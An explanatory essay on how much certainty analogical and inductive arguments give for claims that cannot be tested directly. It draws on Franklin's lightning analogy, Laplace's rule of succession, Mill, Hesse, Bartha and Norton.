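# Reasoning by analogy and by induction: how much certainty analogy can give about claims that cannot be tested directly

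## What are analogical and inductive arguments, and what is an untestable claim?

An analogical argument infers that one thing has a feature because something similar has it. An induction infers a general pattern, or the next case, from many observed cases. People rely on both every day and can usually check the result. A cook who has only ever used hens' eggs expects a duck egg to set in a custard, and can find out by baking one for half an hour. But people also argue by analogy about claims that they cannot test, or cannot test for decades, such as whether fish feel pain or how artificial intelligence will affect employment. The outcome cannot correct these arguments, at least not in time, so it is important to know how much certainty they can give.

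### Three forms of argument

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements (the premises) that someone offers as grounds for another statement (the conclusion). Here are three arguments about electricity.

- A deduction: All metals conduct electricity. This rod is metal. Therefore this rod conducts electricity.
- An induction: Every metal that anyone has tried conducts electricity. Therefore the next metal that anyone tries will conduct it.
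- An analogy: Lightning looks, sounds and moves like the spark from an electrical machine. A metal point attracts the spark. Therefore a metal point attracts lightning.

If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* calls such an argument valid, and sound if its premises are in fact true. The induction and the analogy offer no such guarantee, since the next metal may not conduct even if every metal so far has. Arguments of this kind are judged by their strength, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes as a "degree of support", or roughly how probable the premises make the conclusion.

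An inductive argument has this form: a₁, a₂, …, aₙ all have both P and Q, so the next thing with P has Q (or, more boldly, everything with P has Q). An analogical argument has this form: s and t share the features P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, and s has Q, so t has Q or something like Q. The inductive argument relies on n observed cases, whereas the analogical argument relies on n shared features and usually only one case in which anyone has observed Q.

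Many textbooks nonetheless class analogy as a kind of induction, because they call every argument that is not deductive inductive. eCampusOntario's *The Great Divide* cites Wesley Salmon's textbook *Logic* for a similar distinction, in which the premises make the conclusion certain in a deduction and probable in an induction. By that definition, an analogy that makes its conclusion probable is an induction. So is the argument from "most Greeks eat olives" to "Socrates eats olives", although it starts from a generalisation and the induction about metals started from cases.

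Not everyone accepts the division of arguments into deductive and inductive. The philosopher Trudy Govier objected in 1987 that the arguments people meet come in too many forms to fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors dropping the division, partly because authors draw it in incompatible ways. Some go by what the arguer intends, so the same sentence can be a deduction for one speaker and an induction for another. Skillful Reasoning's *Deduction vs. Induction* lists induction from observed cases and argument by analogy as two of four kinds of non-deductive inference. Below, "induction" means only inference from many observed cases. This is for convenience, since asking whether analogy and induction support different degrees of certainty requires a separate word for each.

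Aristotle made this distinction in *Prior Analytics*, where he described argument by example as reasoning "from part to part", and induction as starting from all the particular cases to establish something general. In his example, war against the neighbouring Phocians had harmed the Thebans; Athens and Thebes are also neighbours, so a war between them would be an evil too. The distinction is not perfectly clean even here, because Aristotle's inference relied on a general statement, that war against neighbours is an evil. In the *Topics*, he described an argument from likeness that uses no such statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) considers that argument the closer of the two to what people now mean by analogy, and recommends it when the arguer is unsure which generalisation holds.

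### Franklin's argument about lightning

Dr Lining of Charles Town, South Carolina, asked Benjamin Franklin how he had first thought of drawing lightning down from the sky. Franklin answered in a letter of March 1755, which appears in *The Complete Works in Philosophy, Politics and Morals*, by copying out a note from his laboratory minutes dated 7 November 1749. The note is only a few lines long and is an unusually clear example of an analogical argument.

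It concerns what Franklin called the electrical fluid. Physics Today's *Benjamin Franklin and Lightning Rods* explains the theory behind the name, which is that electricity is a single fluid. According to this theory, rubbing glass with wool or silk moves the fluid from one body to the other without creating or destroying any, leaving one with too much (positive) and the other with too little (negative). Franklin knew from his experiments that metal points attract this fluid, but he did not know whether they attract lightning.

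An analogical argument reasons from a better-known thing, the source (here the electrical fluid), to a conclusion about a less-known thing, the target (here lightning). In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested writing the two side by side in columns. The rows go back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 distinguished the features that source and target are known to share (his "positive analogy"), those in which they are known to differ (the "negative analogy"), and those that the source has and the target may or may not have (which later authors call the "neutral analogy").

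| | Source: electrical fluid in the laboratory | Target: lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Gives light, of a particular colour; moves swiftly and in a crooked line; passes through metals; cracks as it explodes; subsists in water or ice; tears bodies apart, kills animals, melts metals, sets fire to inflammable substances; smells of sulphur | The same twelve features |
| Known differences | An experimenter raises it by rubbing glass; its sparks cross a few inches | It comes from clouds; it crosses a great distance |
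| Unknown features | Bodies can be in a positive or a negative state | Unknown in 1749 whether clouds can be |
| Feature in question | Points attract it | Therefore, probably, points attract it |

The similarities and the last row are Franklin's. His note doesn't list differences, and the two in the table are obvious ones. People who propose an analogy tend to collect the resemblances and leave the differences to critics. The row of unknown features is also useful, because each entry raises a question to investigate about the target. Franklin later answered the one in the table by finding some clouds in each electrical state.

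The note ends by calling for a test of its conclusion: "Let the experiment be made." Thomas-François Dalibard made it in France in May 1752 (the date is from the magazine Invention & Technology) and confirmed that lightning was electrical. From then on nobody needed the twelve resemblances in order to believe it, though they had helped to pick out an experiment worth doing.

Another story in the same letter shows how much difference that last step makes. Franklin had also conjectured, with no analogy behind the idea, that the pores of glass become too narrow towards the middle for the electrical fluid to pass, and that this was why the fluid does not pass through the wall of a glass bottle. To confirm this, he ground away five-sixths of the thickness of the glass on one side of a bottle, expecting the fluid to leak through what was left, but the bottle took a charge as well as before. He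 admitted that he ought to have done the experiment before writing the idea down, and remarked that suppositions, "however ingenious, are often mere mistakes". It took experiments to show which of his two ingenious ideas about electricity was right.

Suppose no one could ever have tested the idea about lightning. People could still check the premises, for example by comparing the colour of a spark with the colour of a flash, and they could still add a thirteenth resemblance. But the only support for the conclusion today would be the resemblances and whatever else people could find out indirectly. The same is true of every analogical argument about an untestable claim.

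### Probability and initial plausibility

An arguer may want an analogy to show that a claim is probable or that it is worth testing, and Franklin wanted both. He asked, "is it not probable they agree likewise in this?" and then called for the experiment.

An analogical argument may claim a degree of probability for its conclusion. The arguer holds that the conclusion is likely, or at least likelier than it was before anyone noticed the resemblances. John Stuart Mill took this view in *A System of Logic*, where every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion, though that probability may still be tiny. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they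 too have inhabitants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as an argument that gives very weak support, though it allows that Reid may have been arguing for a probability.

The other is initial plausibility, which philosophers usually call "prima facie plausibility". It means there is enough reason to investigate a hypothesis, with no probability stated. The standard example comes from the chemist Joseph Priestley. In 1769 people knew that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence on anything inside it. Priestley pointed out that a hollow shell of even density likewise exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He suggested that the electrical force might do the same. Many other laws were compatible with what people then knew about electricity, and Priestley was not trying to establish how probable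 this one was. The analogy gave a reason to investigate it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as passing a first screening.

In practice the two run together. Charles Darwin wrote in a letter of 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, along with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he could therefore try whether it explained a large number of facts. He claimed a little probability, in other words, and used it as a licence to investigate. (Some historians reject this reading of his argument.)

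It is still useful to distinguish whether a hypothesis is worth testing from how probable it is, because a hypothesis can be well worth testing even if it is probably false. A doctor may order a scan to rule out a tumour while thinking the chance of one is two in a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is doubtful that one notion can be translated into the other. Someone who expresses all beliefs as probabilities may well assign one to a hypothesis because it was judged worth testing, but the probability does not show which criteria the hypothesis met.

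An argument can show that a claim is plausible enough to investigate without showing that it is likely to be true. This distinction is harder to keep in mind when the claim is untestable. Nobody can carry out the investigation, so it is tempting to treat "worth taking seriously" as if it meant "fairly likely".

### Four reasons why a claim may escape a direct test

A direct test is an observation or experiment on the target itself that could show the claim to be false. Here, "untestable" means only that a claim is not open to a direct test; there may still be indirect evidence for or against it. Darwin, for example, could not watch natural selection produce a new order of mammals, but he could ask whether it explained the fossils and the distribution of species. How much indirect evidence is available depends on why a direct test is not possible.

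Sometimes a claim cannot be tested directly because no one could make the observation needed to test it. I can see you wince when the dentist's drill touches a nerve, and with the right machine I could watch your brain while it happens, but I cannot observe the pain itself, and better instruments would only show me more of your brain.

Sometimes the target is out of physical reach. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint radiation, called Hawking radiation, and no one can observe it around a real black hole. Distance and the limits of equipment prevent observation, and such limits change over time. Reid could not test his claim about the planets in 1785, but spacecraft have since landed on Mars and tested the soil for signs of life.

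Sometimes a claim cannot be tested directly because the test would be unethical. Researchers who suspect that a drug causes fatal heart failure could find out by giving it to a few hundred healthy people. They know how to run the trial and what result would count against their suspicion, but they are not allowed to run it.

Some claims cannot be tested directly because they concern events that have not happened yet. No one can now observe how artificial intelligence will have affected employment by 2045. A claim can also be untestable for two of these reasons at once. We cannot directly test whether a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine, because the event has not happened and no one may cause it to find out.

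Claims about the future, unlike the others, become testable with time if the forecaster named a quantity and a date. Anyone will be able to count the jobs in 2045, but a prediction that a technology will "transform society" may never become testable. Many old forecasts can already be checked, so one can find out how often people who reasoned from earlier cases were right. There is no comparable record for claims about other people's pain, because nobody has ever been able to check them. Even for a forecast, the answer may come after the decision it was needed for. A government that wants to prepare for the effects of a new technology on employment has to act before it can count the jobs, and until then its forecast is as untested as a claim about a black hole.

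## Why do analogies usually support less certainty than inductions?

An induction relies on many observed cases of a feature, and an analogy usually on only one. According to *Analogical Induction or Analogy*, a passage from an older logic textbook, the two are the same kind of reasoning, but scientific induction gives certain conclusions and analogy only probable ones. No induction justifies certainty, but the passage is mostly right to rank induction above analogy. The mathematics of repeated trials helps explain why, and where the ranking is wrong.

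### What repetition adds

Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (an English translation of a book based on his 1795 lecture), used an urn to illustrate how much a run of successes should raise our confidence in the next one. The urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times, so either one ball is white or both are. The chance of drawing two whites in a row is 1/4 if only one ball is white, and 1 if both are. Laplace took the two possibilities to be equally likely at the start, which makes their probabilities after the draws 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that a third draw is white is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

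In most inductions the unknown chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. Laplace treated every value in that range as equally likely beforehand, and found that after n successes in n trials the probability of another success is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Mathematicians call this the rule of succession. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry in an online reference work, explains it with billiard balls, without calculus. Roll one ball along a table and mark where it stops. Then roll n more, and count each one that stops to the left of the mark as a success. The mark's position represents the unknown chance of success, since a mark farther to the right makes success more likely. Suppose all n balls stop on the left. The n + 1 balls on the table leave n + 2 gaps where the next ball could stop, all equally likely. Of these, n + 1 are to the left of the mark, so the next ball's chance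 of stopping on the left is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If only two of five balls had stopped on the left, that chance would be 3/7.

The same assumptions also give the probability that the next hundred trials all succeed, which is (n + 1)/(n + 101).

| Successes so far, with no failures | Next trial succeeds | Next hundred trials all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/101, about 0.01 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/102, about 0.02 |
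| 10 | 11/12, about 0.92 | 11/111, about 0.10 |
| 100 | 101/102, about 0.99 | 101/201, about 0.50 |

Repeated observations soon make the next case nearly certain, but they support a generalisation much less strongly. After a hundred metals have conducted electricity, the chance that the next hundred all will is only about one half. Most of us feel surer than that about metals, so we must be relying on something besides the number of metals tested.

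Each trial is informative because it could have had the opposite result. If one of the first ten had failed, the probability for the next would be 10/12 instead of 11/12. Experimenters who tested a hundred metals had a hundred chances to find one that does not conduct.

Aristotle's argument about the Athenians and their neighbours belongs in the second row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses his argument by example as an induction from a single case followed by a deduction. By Laplace's rule, a single case raises the probability for the next war from 1/2 to 2/3, but barely raises it for the general statement that war against neighbours is an evil.

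These figures assume that every value of the unknown chance is equally likely beforehand, which is often false. Someone who gets a coin from a bank has good reason to think it nearly fair, and after throwing ten heads should not expect an eleventh with a probability of 11/12. Some philosophers have also doubted that the unknown chance exists, but the rule does not need it. C. D. Broad stated a version for a finite series of trials that refers only to the fraction of successes in the whole series, and Zabell (1989) proves that it gives the same answer.

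The other assumption, which matters more for comparing induction with analogy, is that all the cases, including the next one, share the same unknown chance. Laplace gave the example of a game in which someone changes the coin at each throw. Because the earlier throws used other coins, "the past can shed no light upon the future".

### Why shared features do not add up in the same way

Analogies also have something to count, the features that two things share. Aristotle had distinguished induction from analogy by how many cases each starts from. In section 84 of his *Logic*, which Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche edited from his manuscript in 1800, Immanuel Kant added that they extend our knowledge in different directions. Induction goes from one feature in many things of a kind to the same feature in all of them, while analogy goes from many features that two things share to the remaining features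 of one of them. Kant did not claim that ten shared features support an analogy as well as ten trials support an induction. He regarded both forms as presumptions that fall short of necessity, and he thought that an analogy with the earth could support at most the conclusion that the moon has rational inhabitants, not that they are human.

Suppose astronomers find another planet going round the sun. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, thought they could conclude with great probability that it turns on its axis, because all the known planets do and this points to a common cause. If they knew of eight planets that turn, the rule of succession would give a probability of 9/10. But they know of only one planet with inhabitants, so to judge whether the new planet has any, they have to argue from the features it shares with the earth.

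Mill thought that an argument by analogy had some force. He wrote that in a complete induction, comparing instances has already shown that the shared features and the further feature always go together, but in an analogy nobody has shown this. Life on earth presumably depends on some of the earth's properties, but we don't know which. Any property that another planet shares with the earth might be one of them, so it adds a little to the probability of life there, and any known difference takes a little away. If we know a good deal about both things, the proportion of known properties on which they agree gives the probability. Where B agrees with A in nine out of ten known properties, Mill put the odds at nine to one, a probability of 0.9, that B will have any given further property that derives from A's more basic ones.

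Both methods can therefore give 0.9, but from different kinds of evidence. The eight planets that turn are eight observations of the feature in question, and any of them could have lacked it. The nine shared features are observations of other properties. If the new planet has an atmosphere, that is a tenth point of agreement with the earth, but not a second case of an inhabited planet.

In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod tried to justify this kind of argument by treating the features as the trials. On this view, the features of the source are like balls in an urn, white if the target shares them and black if it does not. The features we know about are the balls we have drawn. If nine out of ten balls drawn at random are white, then most of the balls in the urn are probably white, so the next one, which stands for the feature in question, is probably white too. (The rule of succession would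 put the probability that the next ball is white at 10/12 rather than Mill's 9/10.) If Harrod was right, an analogy is an induction about features, and it can be as strong as any other induction.

Unlike balls, however, features don't come already divided into units we can count. A newly discovered plant might agree with a familiar one in nine respects and differ only in its leaves. If the familiar plant's root is poisonous, Mill's rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the new plant's root is too. A second botanist comparing the same plants might count eleven differences in the leaves, including their length, colour and veins. The plants would then agree in nine respects out of twenty, and the probability would fall to 0.45, even though the botanists don't disagree about any fact. One could also count Franklin's twelve resemblances differently, since four of them (tearing bodies apart, killing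 animals, melting metals and setting fire to things) might as well be a single entry for violent effects.

Trials can raise a similar difficulty, since ten tests on one copper rod test only one metal. An experimenter can deal with that by testing another metal, but it is unclear what would count as adding exactly one more feature to an analogy.

Harrod's urn also requires a random draw, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the presentation of an analogical argument is "always partisan". The arguer selects the features and may also choose the source. Mill pointed out that amber shares some properties with vegetable products and others with minerals, so someone arguing about amber can compare it to resin or to stone, depending on the conclusion they want.

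Even someone who argues carefully cannot sample features at random. Reid listed resemblances that astronomers could find with a telescope. A telescope in 1785 could not show what the soil was made of, which matters more to anything living there. When a target is out of reach, we know only the features visible from a distance, and these may be a poor guide to the others.

Inductions can suffer from biased samples too, but random sampling can remedy this for some of them. Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), described a method of sampling that would in the long run take every object in a collection equally often. He wrote that induction by this method "far surpasses every other in certainty", but that it is possible only where one can enumerate the collection. A pollster can number the names on an electoral roll and draw some of them by lot, but the earth's features have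 no natural count, so nobody can draw from them at random.

Mill also required that we know a good deal about both things, and he thought that arguments for life on other planets fail this requirement. Some planets seemed to have an atmosphere, clouds and polar snow, and he granted that their known resemblances to the earth clearly outweighed the known differences. But he gave the resemblances only "trifling weight" because the unknown properties were so much more numerous. Mill did not name Reid here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the passage as a dismissal of Reid's argument.

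Laplace had looked at much the same evidence and come to the opposite view. The sun's light and heat bring forth plants and animals on the earth, and he thought it unnatural to suppose that they would have no such effect on Jupiter, which has its own days, nights and years. He warned against expecting the inhabitants of other planets to resemble us, but he considered their existence "very probable". Two people who accept Laplace's assumptions about a run of trials will calculate the same probability from it, but the two men had no agreed way to calculate how strongly Jupiter's resemblance to the earth supported the existence of life there.

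Mill valued faint analogies as guides to experiments that might settle the matter. He thought much less of them where nobody could do the experiment, as with speculations about the moon and planets, which he called "no more than an interesting theme for the pleasant exercise of imagination". He would presumably have said the same of most analogical arguments about claims that cannot be tested directly, unless the resemblance was very close and the things compared were already well known.

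### Similarities that count for nothing, or against

Some similarities support no conclusion at all, however one counts them. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example that compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "has the same length as" among line segments. The two relations are alike in three ways. Every swan matches itself in colour, and every line matches itself in length. In both cases, if one matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, so by analogy lines of the same length should be too, which is absurd. The three similarities are real, and no obvious difference between the relations counts against them, but we know that they have nothing to do with why swans flock together.

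Mill had an answer to such examples, since he excluded any property already known to be unconnected with the conclusion. But the strength of the argument then depends on what we know about which properties are connected with the conclusion, and we count properties only after that, if at all.

Mill's discussion of the moon shows that a similarity can count against the conclusion. The moon, like the earth, is solid and nearly spherical and receives about the same amount of heat and light from the sun. If we knew nothing else about it, he thought, these resemblances would make inhabitants somewhat more probable. But the moon appears to have no clouds or water and hardly any air, and on earth animals cannot live without these. So if anything lives on the moon, its life must depend on quite different causes, which would have to come from the ways the moon differs from the earth. The more the moon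 resembles the earth in other respects, the fewer such differences there are to make life possible, so the resemblances that would otherwise favour inhabitants make them less probable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for analogical inference, although such rules exist for elementary kinds of induction. The philosopher John Norton denies that any form of argument, including induction, has a fixed strength. Some inductions are weaker than a good analogy.

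### When one case is better evidence than a hundred

David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that all our reasoning about matters of fact rests on a kind of analogy, because we expect a cause to have the effects we have seen from similar causes. Keynes agreed. In *The Nature of Argument by Analogy* (2012), a chapter of his 1921 book put online in 2012, he argued that the instances behind any generalisation must resemble one another at least in being instances of it, so every induction depends partly on analogy. If they are right, analogy and induction are not wholly separate methods, even though analogies usually support less certainty. The hundred metals, for example, support a conclusion about the next one only because it resembles them.

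Someone who expects the next swan to be white may be relying on the belief that all swans are white, or only on the belief that all swans in the neighbourhood are. According to Joseph Agassi's *Analogies as Generalizations* (1964), these beliefs differ only in the choice of class. But that choice can decide whether the prediction is right. Europeans had seen many white swans before any of them saw the black swans of Australia, and those sightings remained a good guide to the next swan on the Thames.

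An induction from a long record can fail even when the next case comes from the same setting as the earlier ones. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. After a hundred days of food, the rule of succession gives the chicken a probability of 101/102 of being fed on the next. The rule fails here because it assumes a constant chance of food. The man was feeding the bird in order to eat it, so food was nearly certain until the bird was fat enough, and then it stopped. If an older hen in the same yard had already been fattened and killed, an analogy from that single case would have been better evidence of what would happen to the chicken than its own hundred days of food.

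Inductions can also fail in mathematics. Laplace describes how Pierre de Fermat looked for a formula that would produce only prime numbers (numbers divisible only by themselves and 1). Fermat tried raising 2 to a power of 2 and adding 1. The second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth powers of 2 give 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime. He concluded that the formula always worked, though he admitted he had no proof. Leonhard Euler later found that the next number in the series, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. After four successes, the rule of succession would give a fifth a probability of 5/6, but primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so there was no good reason to suppose that the fifth number was as likely to be prime as the others.

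According to Laplace, Francis Bacon made the error of putting things into one series that did not belong together. Bacon argued that the daily motion from east to west is fastest in the stars, gets slower from Saturn to Jupiter and on down to the moon, is just perceptible in the air, and is almost nil in the sea. He concluded that the earth does not move at all. Laplace replied that the air and the sea are parts of the earth and share whatever motion it has. Bacon therefore should not have compared them with the stars, and adding more planets to the series would not have corrected that mistake.

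Knowing the cause of a regularity can also make us more confident than the number of observed cases alone would justify. Laplace reckoned that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days in the five thousand years of recorded history, so by his rule the odds on its rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Mill made a similar point about distance. Because we know what causes day and night, we know that they alternate on every body in the solar system except the sun. From the record of sunrises alone, he wrote, we could not extend the conclusion beyond the orbits of the earth and the moon.

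If knowledge of this kind can outweigh a million sunrises, perhaps it can also make repetition unnecessary. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1992 that we can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment if we control the materials well enough and our background assumptions are secure. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound does not need to test ninety-nine more before publishing the figure. By the rule of succession, one success gives a probability of only 2/3 that a second pure sample will melt at the same temperature, but the chemist would be much more confident than that.

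Cartwright's argument is some help in answering Mill's question, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, of why a single instance is sometimes enough when elsewhere any number of instances without an exception proves very little. The encyclopedia gives the example of passengers on a bus. If one seated passenger is moving northward, so are all the others, because the bus is carrying them. But if the first thirty passengers were all born on a prime-numbered day of the month, we would still be unwise to bet heavily that the thirty-first passenger was too, because the bus has no bearing on birthdays.

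Repetition still matters. The chemist can rely on one sample because chemists have already measured many other substances and found that pure samples of the same compound melt at the same temperature. Most analogical arguments lack this kind of earlier evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to treating every analogy as an induction from one case for this reason, since we often do not know whether source and target are of a single kind, or which of their properties are essential. Reid had no comparable evidence that planets with moons tend to be inhabited.

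Repetition therefore helps only if whatever produced the feature in the old cases is also at work in the new one. This is often easy to accept when we reason from a hundred metals to the next metal, but it is usually in doubt when we reason from the earth to Jupiter. Analogies tend to support less certainty for this reason, as well as because they lack repetition. Having many observations on one side of the comparison does not remove the doubt. If a thousand mice have taken a drug without harm, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next mouse will also be unharmed. But that probability does not apply to the first person to take the drug, and testing another thousand mice would do very little to show whether people react to it as mice do.

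## What makes one analogical argument stronger than another?

If a drug is harmless to mice, comparing how mouse and human livers break it down would tell us more about whether it will be harmless to people than dosing another thousand mice. It is harder to say in general what sort of knowledge strengthens an analogical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight rules of thumb from textbooks, including that an analogy is stronger when there are more similarities, fewer differences, better knowledge of both things and a more cautious conclusion. These rules can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought in 1933 that Reid's argument for life on other planets was "suggestive" because Reid concluded so little from it, while Mill gave it hardly any weight because so much about the planets was unknown.

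A more basic problem with counting similarities, as Mill did, is that the same similarities can support one inference but not another. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, gave the example of a red robin whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak is scratched. We expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but we don't expect its beak to be scratched. The two birds are equally alike in both inferences, so no similarity score can explain why one inference is good and the other bad. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, added the example of two children who look alike. We might infer one child's shirt size from the other's, but we would not infer that one is called Skippy because the other is.

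The arguments differ in how the similarity is connected to the conclusion. A bird's proportions depend on its species, whereas a scratch depends on what has happened to it. Hesse called the similarities "horizontal" relations, because they run across her two columns from source to target, and called the connections within each column "vertical". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most prominent theories of analogy rely on some measure of overall similarity between source and target. Hesse also set a condition on the vertical relations.

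### Causes and essential differences

Hesse thought the vertical relations in a good analogical argument had to be causal. In her view, the features that the source and target share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred in the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causes could operate in the target. She also required that the known differences not include any essential property or causal relation of the source.

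Hesse's example of an essential difference comes from the theory of heat. Physicists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries compared heat to a fluid, since it flows from hotter places to colder ones, and the comparison helped them develop the theory of heat conduction. But by the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other, so heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse concluded that the analogy had become unacceptable.

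The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a difference is essential depends on what the arguer wants to conclude. For example, comparing heat to a fluid still lets us predict which way heat will flow between a hot brick and a cold one, but not how much heat friction can produce.

Requiring a known cause is also too strict. Franklin knew of no causal connection between the twelve features shared by lightning and electricity and the attraction to points. He knew only that the features and the attraction occurred together in the laboratory, and that was enough to make the experiment worth doing.

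A causal connection in the source is also not enough to make an analogy strong. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, lists analogies that fail despite such a connection. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales live underwater and have no gills. Anyone who knows that whales come up to breathe can see the essential difference. Nineteenth-century physicists had no comparable knowledge about light when they argued that, being a wave, it must travel through some medium as sound and water waves do. Norton remarks that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped them, because the argument looked strong until physicists discovered more about light.

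### Matching systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that an analogy depends on relations rather than on simple features. In early models of the atom, the nucleus's attraction keeps an electron in orbit, just as the sun's attraction keeps a planet in orbit, although an atom does not look like the solar system. "The attraction keeps the planet in orbit" links two other relations, attracting and orbiting, and Gentner gave most weight to matches of this higher order. She held that a feature is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a connected system of matching relations than if it stands alone. She and her colleagues built this idea into a computer program, the structure-mapping engine, which originally scored comparisons by the form of the relations and ignored their subject matter.

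The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example against Gentner. Because of the cold, the Antarctic lakes share more relations with present-day Mars than with ancient Mars, so by her principle they are stronger evidence for life on Mars today than for life there in the past. This is backwards, because cold hinders life. The microbes do counter the objection that nothing could survive the temperatures on present-day Mars, but the warmer planet would still have been the likelier home. Ranking the two arguments correctly requires knowing whether a matching cause promotes or prevents the feature being inferred, which the form of a relation does not reveal.

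### A clear connection and no known critical difference

In a 2010 book, the philosopher Paul Bartha kept much of Hesse's approach but dropped her insistence on causes. He set two requirements. First, the arguer must state a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the feature in question. This connection may be a cause, a correlation, an explanation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. There is no such reason if we know of a critical difference, meaning a difference in something that the feature depends on in the source.

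In mathematics it is easy to see why one should start from the connection. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 20, for example, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25 and a 6 by 4 rectangle only 24. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, and to find out which differences are critical one has to look at the proof. One proof uses the fact that for any two positive numbers

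ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)²,

with equality only when a = b. Fixing the perimeter fixes a + b, so the area is largest when the sides are equal. The guess about boxes therefore depends on whether this fact about two numbers has a counterpart for three. It does, and applying it to the areas of the three different faces of a box (ab, bc and ca) proves that the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension is not a critical difference.

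The same procedure works, with less certainty, for a drug. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine (Demerol), made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Bartha's requirements apply to his argument as follows.

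1. *State the connection in the source.* Morphine both curves a mouse's tail and relieves pain. Nobody in 1934 knew how, and researchers did not demonstrate the receptors on which such drugs act until 1973. But nobody knew of another drug that curved the tail, so it was reasonable to suspect that both effects came from the same action on the nervous system.
2. *Pick out what the connection depends on.* The curved tail is a sign that this action is taking place, and the structure of the molecule probably has something to do with it. It does not matter that morphine comes from poppies.
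3. *Look for critical differences.* Meperidine is synthetic, which would be critical to a conclusion about how to grow it but is not critical to one about pain. If meperidine had curved the tail by acting directly on the muscles, that would have been a critical difference, but there was no evidence that it did.
4. *Draw the conclusion.* It was plausible enough to test that meperidine relieves pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it does.

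The procedure ends in a judgement of initial plausibility, not a probability. Its second requirement, that there be no known critical difference between the two cases, is also easier to meet the less one knows about the target. Schaumann could examine his compound and give it to more mice, so the absence of any known critical difference gave his analogy some support. A planet about which astronomers know almost nothing also has no known critical differences from the earth, but that gives an analogy between them little support.

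Norton objects that the model, though detailed, leaves the decisive points to intuition. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, largely concedes this but says he never meant to supply a logic with fixed rules. He had in mind a discussion between an advocate of an analogy and a moderately sceptical critic, and the requirements give them something definite to argue about.

### General rules and local facts

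Davies and Russell wanted background knowledge that would make the conclusion of an analogy certain. In their example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, then Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, it does not follow that Bob's is. The reason is that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine its value and do not determine its colour. Davies and Russell call a statement of this kind a determination rule. In general, a set of features F determines a feature G if any two things that agree in F also agree in G:

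for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Because the two cars agree in all six features, the rule and John's price together entail Bob's.

We seldom have such a rule. Even for cars, these six features do not explicitly include mileage or past accidents, which are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example. (Extra features do no harm, since two cars that also match in colour still match in value.) Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing everything that might affect the result, partly to guard against reactions that no theory predicts. The encyclopedia concludes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy without one.

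Norton denies that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks an analogical argument is justified by some local fact that covers both source and target, and that people have to investigate this fact as they would any other. One of his examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. Galileo used a telescope to watch the boundary between the bright and dark parts of the waxing moon. Bright points appeared in the dark part and grew until they joined the bright part. On earth, the rising sun lights up mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow, so Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains too.

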